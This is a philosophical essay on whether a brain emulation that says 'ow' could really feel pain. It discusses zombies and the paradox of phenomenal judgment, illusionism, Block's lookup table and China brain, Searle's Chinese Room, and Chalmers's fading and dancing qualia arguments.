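A report could be better evidence if it came from a system that had never been shown anything people have written about the mind. Suppose engineers build a robot like this that can perceive and reason, and one day it asks why red looks the way it does. If you think a conscious robot had a 60% chance of asking this and an unconscious one had a 20% chance, and you were 50% confident that the robot was conscious, its question should raise your confidence to 75%. These numbers are invented, and the size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two chances of asking.

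Chalmers gives a reason to think the ratio is closer to one. He imagines a machine that has some concept of itself and direct access to what it perceives. Asked how it knows there is a red tricycle in front of it, it would probably answer "I just see it." It would not mention sensors 78 to 84, because an efficient design has no need to give it access to its own low-level parts. From its point of view, red looks one way and blue another, and if it were reflective it might start to wonder why. This explanation works whether or not the machine is conscious, so an unconscious machine of this design might well ask the question too.

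Reports from a system that has learned from human speech are weaker evidence still. In *Zombies! Zombies?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines feeding an unconscious AI the conversation of a thousand amateurs discussing consciousness. The AI would then talk about consciousness roughly as sensibly as they do, but he calls this a "recorded imitation" of someone else talking. The emulation, by contrast, produces the woman's sentences through a copy of the process that produces them in her, without having been given them to imitate.

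### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

If the emulation's reports are poor evidence because it would make them anyway, one can ask the same about ours. Chalmers describes his own zombie twin, who writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. Physical causes fully explain why the twin types what he types. The same causes are at work in Chalmers, so they explain his typing as well, and the explanation never mentions experience. He calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. It arises from four claims:

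1. Physical events have only physical causes.
2. The physical facts settle what we judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not by themselves entail that we are conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

A "judgment" here is just a state that disposes someone to say yes when asked and to act accordingly, so zombies make judgments too. The first two claims imply that our judgments about consciousness have a physical explanation. The third means that this explanation doesn't imply that we are conscious, so it is hard to see how those judgments could amount to knowledge.

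Memory is relevant to what people do even though brain science doesn't mention it, because a complete account of a woman's neurons as she goes back for her keys would entail that she remembered them. But if zombies are conceivable, no account of her neurons entails that she feels anything, so the relevance of experience can't be defended in the same way. Physicalists who think zombies are conceivable but impossible therefore face the paradox almost as much as dualists do. Chalmers leaves open whether experience causes behaviour, and claims only that we don't need it to explain behaviour.

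Dennett uses the zombie's apparent sincerity to argue against the idea of zombies. His "zimbo" is a zombie that monitors itself through unconscious states about its other internal states, and further states about those. It believes it is conscious, and no test that it or anyone else could run would correct it. Any zombie that behaves like a person would have to be a zimbo, and Dennett thinks a zimbo would lack nothing that a conscious person has. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), he treats belief in zombies as a rare philosophical position that refutes itself.

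Nigel Thomas asks what a zombie is doing when it says "I am conscious". It doesn't seem to be lying, since it isn't trying to deceive anyone. If it is honestly mistaken, we might be making the same mistake. If its words mean something else and are true, perhaps ours mean that too. Lynch (2006), in *Zombies and the case of the phenomenal pickpocket*, develops the possibility of honest mistake. He argues that if zombies are possible, he could be turned into one, and so he isn't certain that he is conscious now. He considers accepting this scepticism or declaring our beliefs about our own experience completely infallible, but prefers to conclude that zombies are impossible.

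### Knowing an experience by having it

Chalmers replies that these arguments misunderstand how we know about our experiences. A belief usually counts as knowledge because the thing it is about caused it, or because a reliable process produced it. You know there is a table in the room because light from the table reached your eyes. But you could be hallucinating the table, and a causal connection alone can't rule that out. He thinks we have no comparable doubt about whether we are conscious, so our knowledge of it can't rest on a causal connection.

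Chalmers argues that the woman's belief that her hand hurts is justified by her acquaintance with the pain itself, which her zombie twin lacks. To the objection that she would have believed this even without the pain, he answers, "So what?" She does have the pain as evidence. He accepts that we can be wrong about our experiences, since someone who is distracted can misjudge what she is feeling.

Tim Bayne has objected that this account fails for the same reason Chalmers gives for rejecting the others. Chalmers summarises the objection in his replies to critics: if a reliable connection can't provide certainty, neither can acquaintance. The zombie twin, after all, also judges that she is acquainted with her pain. Chalmers would say that this matters only to an onlooker, who can't tell the two women apart. Whether that reply is enough depends on whether someone can have evidence without being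 able to tell that they have it.

Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, defends a dualism on which experiences have no physical effects. She thinks the paradox comes from combining a dualist view of qualia with a physicalist view of the person who has them. If the thinker is only a brain, she and her twin without experiences look equally deluded. A consistent dualist can say that thoughts about experience are partly made of experience, so the thinker and her twin don't have all the same thoughts.

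These replies may preserve the woman's knowledge of her own pain, but they don't help the technicians tell whether the emulation is conscious. A conscious emulation can know that it is conscious in the way she knows that she is in pain, but one that isn't conscious will say the same things about acquaintance.

### Yudkowsky's argument from the causes of speech

Yudkowsky thinks Chalmers's answer makes the problem worse. He suggests closing your eyes, attending to your own awareness and saying aloud, "I am aware that I am aware." People who find zombies easy to imagine tend to picture consciousness as a listener who hears our thoughts and does nothing. In this exercise, you seem to notice the listener and then report it aloud. If so, the listener affects the physical world, and removing it should change what you say.

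Yudkowsky then points out that Chalmers gave his answer in a book, and that his zombie twin wrote the same book. Yudkowsky concludes that a purely physical "outer Chalmers" would have written every sentence even if nobody had ever felt anything. He calls this outer Chalmers "deranged" because he has no valid reason for what he writes about consciousness. On this view, what the outer Chalmers writes is true in our world only by a separate miracle.

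Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends epiphenomenalism (the view that experiences have no physical effects), replied in the comments. He wrote that if a law of nature connects experience to brains, the match between experience and our talk about it is no more miraculous than any other lawful regularity. He also thought that the outer Chalmers doesn't conclude anything, because without experience his words are as meaningless as a bird's chirps. Such a law would mean that the match is no accident within our world. But it is odd for a law to make our talk about experience true when that talk can be fully explained without experience. A theory on which experience helps to cause the talk avoids this problem.

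Yudkowsky's argument tells mainly against epiphenomenalists, and Chalmers doesn't describe himself as one.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, roughly the idea that a change that preserves whatever makes us talk about experience should also preserve experience. When a woman says "it hurts", an emulation of her brain would reproduce the whole causal sequence behind her words. If her pain is part of that sequence, the emulation should have a pain at the same point.

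This step is less secure than the argument against zombies, because her zombie twin's speech has all the same physical causes as hers, whereas the emulation's shares only the pattern of those causes. A biological naturalist can agree that pain makes her speak but say that something else plays pain's causal role in the emulation, just as a counterfeit note can buy the same coffee as a real one. To answer this, Yudkowsky needs the functionalist claim that whatever plays pain's causal role is pain.

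### The meta-problem and illusionism

People on all sides can ask what in the brain makes us say we are conscious and find consciousness puzzling. Chalmers named this the meta-problem of consciousness in 2018. It concerns behaviour, so cognitive scientists can study it with their ordinary methods. Chalmers's machine with the tricycle is an early sketch of an answer. Wolfgang Schwarz's *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* attributes our puzzlement to a particular way the brain processes sensory input. Creatures that processed it this way would be puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world.

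An accurate emulation would be very useful for this research. Scientists could trace the sentence "I don't see how this could be physical" back through the simulation, altering one step at a time to find out which ones the sentence depended on. They could solve the meta-problem this way without learning whether the emulation was conscious.

Some philosophers think that no further question would remain. According to The Brains Blog's *[CFP] The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers's paper considers whether a solution to the meta-problem could "debunk" our belief in consciousness. Similarly, if psychology can explain why people believe in gods whether or not gods exist, the belief is weaker evidence that they do. In his earlier book, Chalmers called the debunking argument the most powerful one on the reductive side. He rejected it because people posit gods to explain other things, such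 as the order in nature, whereas experience is itself something that needs explaining.

Keith Frankish accepts the debunking and calls his view illusionism. According to Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary he checked in 2025, he thinks that conscious experiences are real but that we are wrong to think they have irreducibly subjective qualities. On his view, the brain represents its states as having such qualities, but none of them do, and the distinctive features of an experience are functional. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* (2019), Frankish asks what could justify continued belief in the extra qualities once science has explained all our intuitions about them. He expects any answer to require extravagant metaphysics.

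Philip Goff's *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* responds to an earlier paper by Frankish. Goff is inclined to think illusionism is both obviously false and self-defeating. A common objection is that seeming to be in pain already hurts. An illusionist has to say that the seeming is also a functional state, which the objector will find as hard to believe as the illusionist's original claim.

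If illusionism is true and the emulation shares the woman's functional organization, then it is under the same illusion as she is, and it is in pain in the only sense in which she ever was. She has no additional inner experience that a functional zombie could lack. A realist about qualia needs further argument to reach this conclusion. But a realist who thinks experience depends on living tissue should explain why we can trust human reports of experience if a machine without that tissue would make the same reports through the same pattern of causes.

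### The giant lookup table

A machine could also say everything the woman would say without having anything like her inner workings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used such a machine to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Programmers would write out every sensible conversation of a certain length, with the machine's replies in the style of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. At each turn, the machine would look up the conversation so far and print the next line.

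No one could build Block's machine. If the other speaker sends twenty messages, each chosen from a thousand possibilities, the machine has to be prepared for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. It would give the same answers as Aunt Bertha, and would also have matched her answers to any other questions, yet he thinks it would have no intelligence of its own.

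Block's argument was about intelligence, but it seems at least as strong for experience. Yudkowsky writes that he can't recall anyone claiming that a giant lookup table is conscious. He considers the table a counterexample to the idea that consciousness is simply a pattern of inputs and outputs.

The table may also seem to be a counterexample to his own principle, since it produces talk about consciousness without being conscious. He responds by asking where its entries came from. A table containing fluent English discussion of the redness of red is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so its origin needs an explanation. If people wrote the entries, or someone generated them by simulating a person, then the talk about experience began with those people or simulations, and the table only stores it.

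In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) rules out tables that sentient beings make by acting out all the responses. He supposes instead that software automatically converts a computational model of a mind into a table to make it run faster. He argues that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table has them. A functionalist could object that the conversion might remove the internal processing that justified crediting the model with those states.

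Suppose the technicians hear "ow" from behind a screen. It might have come from a lookup table, a recording or an emulation. If they look behind the screen and find an emulation whose internal states correspond to the woman's, they can rule out the table and the recording, which almost everyone expects to feel nothing. Their evidence has improved because they inspected what caused the word, which would have been the same in each case. Someone who thinks pain requires living tissue can agree that the emulation is a better candidate for feeling pain than the table and still expect it to feel nothing.

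## Imagined computers that seem to lack experience

A functionalist can agree that a giant lookup table feels nothing, because it doesn't work internally as a person does. Other imagined machines have the same internal organization as a person, but are made of people communicating by radio, or of water pipes. Many people feel sure that these machines would experience nothing. If that is right, functionalism is false, and an emulation could feel nothing too.

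### A nation in place of a brain

*The Game* (1961), a short story by the Soviet physicist Dneprov, describes an early imagined machine of this kind. A professor arranges 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and gives them rules for passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day he tells them that they acted as the parts of a computer and translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. He concludes that machines don't think. A mathematician objects that no single neuron has thoughts either, so the thought might belong to the whole stadium. The professor only makes fun of this idea, replying that the air must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that nobody taking part could know about.

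Dneprov's story is about thinking, but Lawrence Davis described a similar case about pain in a 1974 talk at MIT, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagined a giant robot controlled by offices full of people and telephone lines, which together meet whatever conditions a functionalist theory sets for pain. The functionalist has to say that the robot is in pain, even if the office workers are calmly doing their jobs.

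In the best-known version, from 1978, Ned Block imagines that the government of China persuades a billion citizens to simulate a human mind for an hour. Radios connect the citizens to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display the system's current state to everyone. One citizen's whole job might be to wait until the display shows G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the display to M. That citizen carries out one square of a machine table, like the rule that responds to a pinch in state 4 by producing "ow" and moving to state 7. Most citizens may do nothing all hour, but they are still part of the simulation, because the system's organization includes what they would have done given other inputs.

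Applied to the woman with the pinched hand, the argument runs:

1. If functionalism is true, anything with her functional organization has her experiences.
2. The nation and its artificial body have her functional organization for an hour.
3. The nation experiences nothing.
4. So functionalism is false.

Block claims only that there is a "prima facie doubt" about whether the nation has any mental states, especially qualia, and therefore a doubt about functionalism. He says we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. So a good enough argument for functionalism would make it reasonable to accept that the nation is conscious.

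Later writers often have each citizen play a single neuron instead. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes this version and reports that many people have a strong intuition that the system would lack mental states like ours. This version is much more like a brain emulation than Block's main example, in which the citizens follow a machine table. A machine table treats the state of the whole mind as one item, such as the letter G, so what the citizens do need not resemble anything that happens in a brain. Block was less sure what to say about the neuron version. In a note, he imagines a billion little men who each simulate one neuron, and says that intuition "seems to founder" on this case.

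The two versions also need very different numbers of people. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion is far too few. They put the minimum at 10³⁰’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰, according to Sayan (1987), *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. Numbers like this come from counting the states of a whole system. For example, 100 million parts that can each be on or off have about that many combinations, and a machine table needs an entry for every one. But if each person plays a neuron, about 86 billion people would be enough, or roughly ten times the world's population. The Churchlands' objection is therefore a good one against the machine table version but not against the neuron version.

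Block argues that something can feel pain even if its parts have minds of their own, so the fact that the nation is made of people doesn't show that it can't. Putnam had proposed a rule against this, to avoid attributing pain to swarms of bees. In Block's counterexample, creatures smaller than an electron build tiny spaceships and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like our elementary particles. You settle in their part of the universe, and after a few years of eating and breathing there, your body consists mostly of their ships. He thinks you would still feel pain, since your neurons would work as they always had. He suggests that we doubt the nation has a mind partly because its psychology and neurology differ from ours. This gives us less reason to doubt an emulation, which shares the woman's psychology and, in an abstract sense, her neurology.

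### The Chinese Room

The most famous imagined computer contains only one person. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. Some people claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

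Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when other symbols come in, and they identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument is:

1. The man in the room runs the program that supposedly understands Chinese.
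2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Some critics dispute the first premise, but most of the debate has been about whether the man is the right place to look for understanding.

According to this argument, the room lacks understanding, or more broadly "intentionality", which is the property thoughts have of being about something. Lacking understanding is different from lacking experience. Someone could think that a program might understand Chinese without feeling anything, or that a robot might have a dog's experiences without understanding any language. By 2010 Searle was saying that the argument also showed that programs are insufficient for consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original version doesn't directly support this.

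The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, his notes and the stock of symbols. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron does.

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also finds it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some "bits of paper", form something that does. A letter to The New York Review of Books claims that this phrase shows he has misunderstood the reply. The phrase is at least misleading, since rules that let the man pass for a Chinese speaker would have to cover everything such a speaker might talk about, and would fill far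 more than a few sheets.

The memorizing argument also wrongly assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can crash while the laptop keeps working. In the same way, the man's head might contain a second thinker whose thoughts are not his. Searle replies that the two would be nothing alike, because the English speaker knows that the story is about hamburgers, whereas the Chinese "subsystem" knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and to answer the systems reply, Searle needed to show that the second system knows no more than the man does.

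Searle makes a stronger point when he asks what reason there is to believe in the second thinker at all. Good answers in Chinese are not enough, since a lookup table could give them too. Processing information is not enough either, because by that standard his stomach would also understand. Defenders of the systems reply need to say which internal organization gives a system understanding, and the designers of the Yale program had no very convincing answer.

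### Water pipes in place of neurons

People at Berkeley and MIT suggested what Searle calls the brain simulator reply. Suppose the program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the story and answers questions about it, rather than storing information about restaurants. They argued that if we deny that this machine understands the story, we would also have to deny that she does.

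Searle finds this an odd thing for AI researchers to say. He thought their idea was that the mind is like a program and the brain is like the hardware, so one could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. But he doesn't think copying the brain helps either. He now has the man operate an elaborate set of water pipes. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in an English program which valves to open and close. Each water connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and once the man has opened the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end.

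1. The pipes reproduce the pattern of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain.
2. The man does not understand Chinese, the pipes do not, and the two together do not.
3. So reproducing that pattern is not enough for understanding Chinese.

If we replace "understand Chinese" with "feel pain", this becomes an argument about whether the emulation is conscious. The man operates the valves that simulate the brain's response to a pinch, and the pipes output the word "ow", but supposedly nothing feels pain.

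The argument depends on the claim that the man and the pipes together don't understand or feel the pinch, since nobody had suggested that the man alone would. Searle supports this claim by repeating that the opposite view is absurd, and by saying that the man could in principle memorize the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. This is much harder to imagine than memorizing a rulebook. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and the man would have to keep track of each one using a brain that has no more than that. A being that could do this would be very unlike us, and it is hard to see why we should trust our sense of what would be going on in its head.

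The pipes also avoid some problems with the original room. The Chinese speaker connects the word for "hamburger" with memories of how hamburgers taste, and the pipes contain something that corresponds to those memories and affects the answers in the same way. It is no longer fair to say the system merely links one squiggle to another. Searle could reply that these are only more connections between pipes, but by the same reasoning the Chinese speaker's memories are only more connections between neurons.

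The man's role is a little strange too. He consults a program to decide which valve to turn, so one pipe affects the next only through him. We could remove him by letting the water pressure in each pipe open the valves on the pipes that follow. The parts would then act on one another directly, as neurons do. The argument would rest only on the feeling that water is the wrong material.

Searle thinks the simulator is made of the wrong material. He says it copies only the formal structure of the neuron firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

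### A brain in a book

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981) imagines an enormous book in place of the pipes, with a page for each neuron in Einstein's brain. Numbers on each page record the neuron's connections and how much stimulation makes it fire, and you use other numbers to revise the page afterwards. To ask Einstein a question, you convert its sounds into firings of the neurons used in hearing, work through the pages, and convert the activity of the speech neurons back into sounds.

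Hofstadter is sympathetic to the systems reply, and he didn't intend the book as a refutation of it. But others can use it as one, and in this case what seems to be missing is experience:

1. A person who works through the book of a brain carries out the same computation as an emulation of that brain.
2. Working through the book produces no experience beyond that of the person doing it.
3. So carrying out that computation is not enough for experience.

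This case is closer to a real emulation than the nation or the pipes, since an emulation is also a long list of numbers with a rule for updating them. Anyone who thinks the woman's emulation is in pain purely because of what it computes has to accept that a clerk could cause the same pain by doing the computation with a pencil. They don't have to accept that a closed book on a shelf feels anything, because nothing is updating the numbers in it.

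The second premise seems so plausible partly because the clerk is extremely slow. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse handles ten signals a second, and each signal takes one operation to compute. Simulating one second of synaptic activity then takes 10¹⁵ operations. These are rough assumptions, and a detailed emulation would need many more operations.

| Who does the work | Operations per second | Time to simulate one second |
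|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 1 | About 32 million years |
| A billion clerks sharing the work perfectly | 10⁹ | About 12 days |
| A large computer | 10¹⁵ | One second |

If the woman says "ow" half a second after the pinch, the lone clerk's version takes about 16 million years to produce the same word. A visitor would see the clerk doing arithmetic and would have no chance of noticing a conversation.

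Block argues against functionalism, but he doesn't think slowness should count against a system. He imagines intelligent creatures who seem almost inanimate to us until we watch time-lapse films of them and see them talking. They can only make sense of us by watching films of us in slow motion. It would be strange to deny that they have minds just because they live at a different pace.

We could also start with an emulation that runs as fast as the woman's brain and repeatedly halve the speed of both the emulation and its simulated surroundings. After about fifty halvings, it would run at one operation a second. It would never notice a change, and its memories and remarks would be the same as at full speed. If its pain disappeared along the way, that would make no difference to anything it thought or said.

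Speed could still matter, because experience might depend on a physical process that has to happen quickly, such as electrical activity at a certain frequency. But a computational functionalist can't easily say this, because a computation is the same series of steps however long each step takes. To exclude the clerk for being too slow, they would have to add a condition about physical time to their theory.

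The Churchlands used a comparison with light to argue that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such cases. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), their response to Searle in *Scientific American*, they imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be light. Waving the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are far too weak and too low in frequency to see. A magnet that moves back and forth once a second would have to move hundreds of trillions of times faster to produce visible light. The Churchlands think we could miss the understanding in Searle's room in much the same way.

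The luminous room shows that "I can't see any in there" is a bad argument, but it gives no positive reason to think that the Chinese Room understands anything. Maxwell had a positive reason to think that light consists of electromagnetic waves, because he had calculated the speed of those waves and found that it matched the speed of light. Nobody has a comparable result linking computation to experience. Searle would also object that electromagnetic waves are physical and have effects of their own, whereas he thinks a program's formal properties have no causal power except to produce the program's next stage when it runs.

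### Neurons don't look conscious either

In each of these arguments, we imagine looking inside a machine, notice that nothing in it seems to feel anything, and conclude that it has no experience. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around inside it as in a mill, and said that one would find only parts pushing on one another. We can test this method on the brain, the one kind of machine that we know to be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a visitor inside an enlarged brain would likewise see squirts of neurotransmitters and nothing that explained experience. Using this method, the visitor would wrongly conclude that brains aren't conscious.

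Block anticipates this, and asks whether it is really more intuitive that "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" could have qualia than that a group of little men could. He answers that we have overwhelming reason to ignore such doubts about brains, because we know we have both brains and qualia, but no similar reason to ignore them about the nation of China. Nor can we infer from the nation's screams and winces that it is in pain, since its designers built it to imitate ours.

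This is a fair point about the evidence, and it applies to emulations too. But it only shows that we lack a reason to believe the nation is conscious. Block's reply explains why we should overrule the intuition about brains, but it doesn't make the intuition more reliable about other things. If people would feel that "nothing in there could be conscious" about any mechanism, conscious or not, then feeling it about water pipes is hardly evidence that the pipes aren't conscious.

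In 1984, David Cole tried to produce the opposite intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of its own activity. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, since none of them understood it. They would be wrong, and we could be making the same mistake about the nation of China.

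Block raises a similar problem. Suppose X-rays showed that your head contained thousands of trained fleas, each carrying out one square of your machine table. He can't decide whether you would still know that you had experiences. He points out that his argument holds either way, since he only doubts that such systems have qualia, and anyone who shares that doubt must also doubt that their own head is full of fleas. That seems logically right, but most people who saw the X-rays would probably conclude that fleas can produce experiences, not that they themselves had never been in pain.

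The intuitions still support Chalmers's claim that "pain" doesn't just mean a state with a certain causal role, because people who understand the word can accept that the nation has such a state and still wonder whether it feels pain. They also show that functionalism is surprising enough to need an argument. But they don't settle whether the nation, or an emulation, would in fact feel pain under our laws of nature.

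### Searle's causal powers

Searle says that a machine could obviously think, since we are machines ourselves, and that an artificial one could too if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He allows that Martians might have minds with a quite different chemistry, and regards this as an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he denies that anything has a mind just because it runs a certain program. In his view, the brain produces mental states through its biology, much as mammary glands produce milk, and simulating a brain on a computer would no more produce mental states than simulating lactation would produce milk.

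He concludes that anything with a mind must have "causal powers" equal to those of the brain. He admits that this is trivial, since it only means that whatever produces a mind must be able to produce one.

The usual complaint is that Searle never says what these causal powers are. He writes that he can understand English because he is an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, but he doesn't say which part of the structure matters. So if engineers offered him a silicon brain, he couldn't tell them how to check whether it had the right powers. We could test for photosynthesis by looking for sugar, but we have no such test for pain, since the emulation will say "ow" whether or not it feels any. More recent biological naturalists have tried to fill this gap by proposing particular features of living things.

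Someone can reasonably say that something is missing without saying what it is. People knew that a painting of a leaf makes no sugar long before they understood photosynthesis. But they could check this, whereas Searle's corresponding claim, that the pipes produce no understanding, is the one his opponents dispute. His view about causal powers depends on the thought experiments, so it can't independently support them.

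A functionalist can accept that minds require the brain's causal powers. They would say the relevant powers are those by which neurons affect one another and eventually the muscles, and the emulation has counterparts to them. Searle replies that a program's only power is to produce its own next stage. The functionalist thinks this is enough if the stages correspond to those of a brain.

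## Replacing neurons one at a time

People doubt that the nation of China could be conscious, but neurons don't look conscious either. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) therefore thinks that comparing intuitions about finished machines can't settle the question. He tries to settle it by considering the cases between a human brain and a silicon one. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's brain with silicon in very small steps, while the patient talks and behaves normally. If the silicon brain feels nothing, the patient's experience must have disappeared during the replacement, and Chalmers argues that every account of how it disappeared is hard to believe.

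Chalmers is defending organizational invariance, the principle that in our world, systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organization lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the parts. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. Functional duplicates must also be in matching states at the same time, because otherwise your sleeping twin would count as your duplicate while you were awake.

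### Fading qualia

The surgeons start by replacing one neuron with a chip. The chip converts the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, computes what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. When they replace a neighbouring neuron as well, the two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons only need converters at the edge of the growing silicon region. Eventually no neurons are left, and Chalmers calls the resulting system Robot. His argument runs:

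1. Suppose that Robot has the same functional organization as a conscious person but no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each differs from the last by one neuron, and all of them have the same functional organization.
3. Somewhere in the series, then, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
4. It does not stop suddenly.
5. It does not fade away, because a rational, attentive person would then be badly wrong about their own experience.
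6. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

The argument depends mostly on premises 4 and 5. In support of premise 4, Chalmers points out that if one neuron made the difference between vivid experience and none, surgeons could switch a person's experience on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. They could even replace parts within the neuron until a few molecules made the difference. He says the laws of nature have no such sudden breaks anywhere else, and any place for this one would be arbitrary.

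For premise 5, he imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game with a headache. If Joe's experience has faded, the bright red uniforms might look pale pink to him, the crowd might sound like a distant rumble, and the headache might be a mild twinge. But Joe still exclaims about the bright colours and complains about his throbbing head. He would be sincere, since the processes behind his judgments work just as they did before the surgery, but he would be wrong about almost everything he experiences and could never find out. Experience also fades when we fall asleep, but we lose abilities along with it, whereas Joe can still tell all the shades of red apart.

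Searle describes a different patient, who notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could correspond to his new belief and desire. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly attribute the belief and desire to the chips.

### Dancing qualia

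Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the original person saw red. Fading qualia can't rule this out, because a gradual shift from red to blue wouldn't make anyone badly wrong. Intense experiences would stay intense, and colours that looked different would still look different. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, which uses a switch:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person sees blue where she sees red.
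2. In the series between them, there are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences.
3. If surgeons give one of these systems the other's version of the differing circuit as a backup, they can change its experience by flipping a switch between the two circuits.
4. The person with the switch notices nothing, because her functional organization is the same whichever circuit is in control.
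5. A rational person who was paying attention would notice such a change.
6. So the supposition is false.

Premise 2 is true because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. The limit of a tenth also keeps the patient the same person. If the switch replaced half the brain at once, one could say that it created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Premises 3 and 5 carry the weight. (The argument leaves room for differences too slight to notice. It also doesn't apply directly to duplicates that run much faster or slower than a brain, because their circuits wouldn't work inside one.)

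Chalmers says performing this experiment would be pointless because we know the patient would report no change. He still thinks her report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But people who think her experience of colour would change predict the same report, so it is no better evidence than the emulation's own reports. The argument depends on how implausible it is that she would fail to notice such a change.

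He also warns that if experience depends on what the brain is made of, our own experiences of colour might be switching back and forth all the time, because the molecules in our neurons are constantly changing. Someone who thinks experience requires neurons could answer that a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron.

In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, but he has since changed his mind. Sebastián's *What Panpsychists Should Reject* reports that Chalmers was impressed by research on change blindness, in which people miss large changes in what they are looking at. A patient who misses the flip makes only a momentary mistake, which the disruption of switching circuits might explain, whereas Joe's mistake lasts as long as he remains in that state.

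### Which zombies the arguments rule out

If either argument works, functional zombies are not naturally possible, but zombies could still be metaphysically possible. Chalmers thinks Joe's predicament is implausible but not incoherent. The arguments also start from the empirical fact that some brains are conscious. Under different laws, a brain like ours might have had no experience, and then its silicon duplicate needn't have any either. Chalmers calls his conclusion "nonreductive functionalism", because it makes functional organization sufficient for experience in our world without making them the same thing. Both dualists and physicalists can accept it.

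### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that this wouldn't refute organizational invariance, because the principle only covers systems that share a brain's organization, and silicon systems would not be among them.

This is a good defence of the principle, but it gives less support to the claim that an emulation would be conscious. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that organizational invariance is consistent with the view that only systems made of neurons and similar cells can have a brain's functional organization. He cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with this view. If the view is correct, Chalmers could be right about the principle and the emulation could still feel nothing.

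### How wrong people can be about their own experience

Eric Schwitzgebel denies that Joe's mistake is absurd, because he thinks ordinary people may make similar ones. Some say that at any moment they experience a wide, detailed visual scene, along with background sounds and the feeling of their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel argues that their experiences don't differ this much, so at least one group must be badly wrong. Such a mistake could happen because checking whether you can feel your shoes may produce the feeling, just as opening a refrigerator turns on the light.

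One could reply that these mistakes are less serious than Joe's. People who miss a change in a picture can usually see it once someone tells them where to look, but Joe would not discover that his headache was only a twinge no matter how long he concentrated on it.

Schwitzgebel also argues that the thought experiments are set up so that introspection has to fail. Suppose, as a simplification, that a region at the front of the brain produces our judgments about what we are experiencing, using signals from visual areas at the back. If surgeons replace the visual areas with chips that send exactly the same signals, the front region will produce the same judgments, so we should expect the patient to notice nothing whether or not the experience has changed.

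Chalmers supports premise 5 of the fading argument by saying that in every familiar case, rational conscious beings can judge their experiences fairly accurately. But all the familiar cases involve brains made of neurons. Someone who thinks neurons matter has a reason to expect introspection to become unreliable when surgeons remove the neurons and preserve the signals. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the premise.

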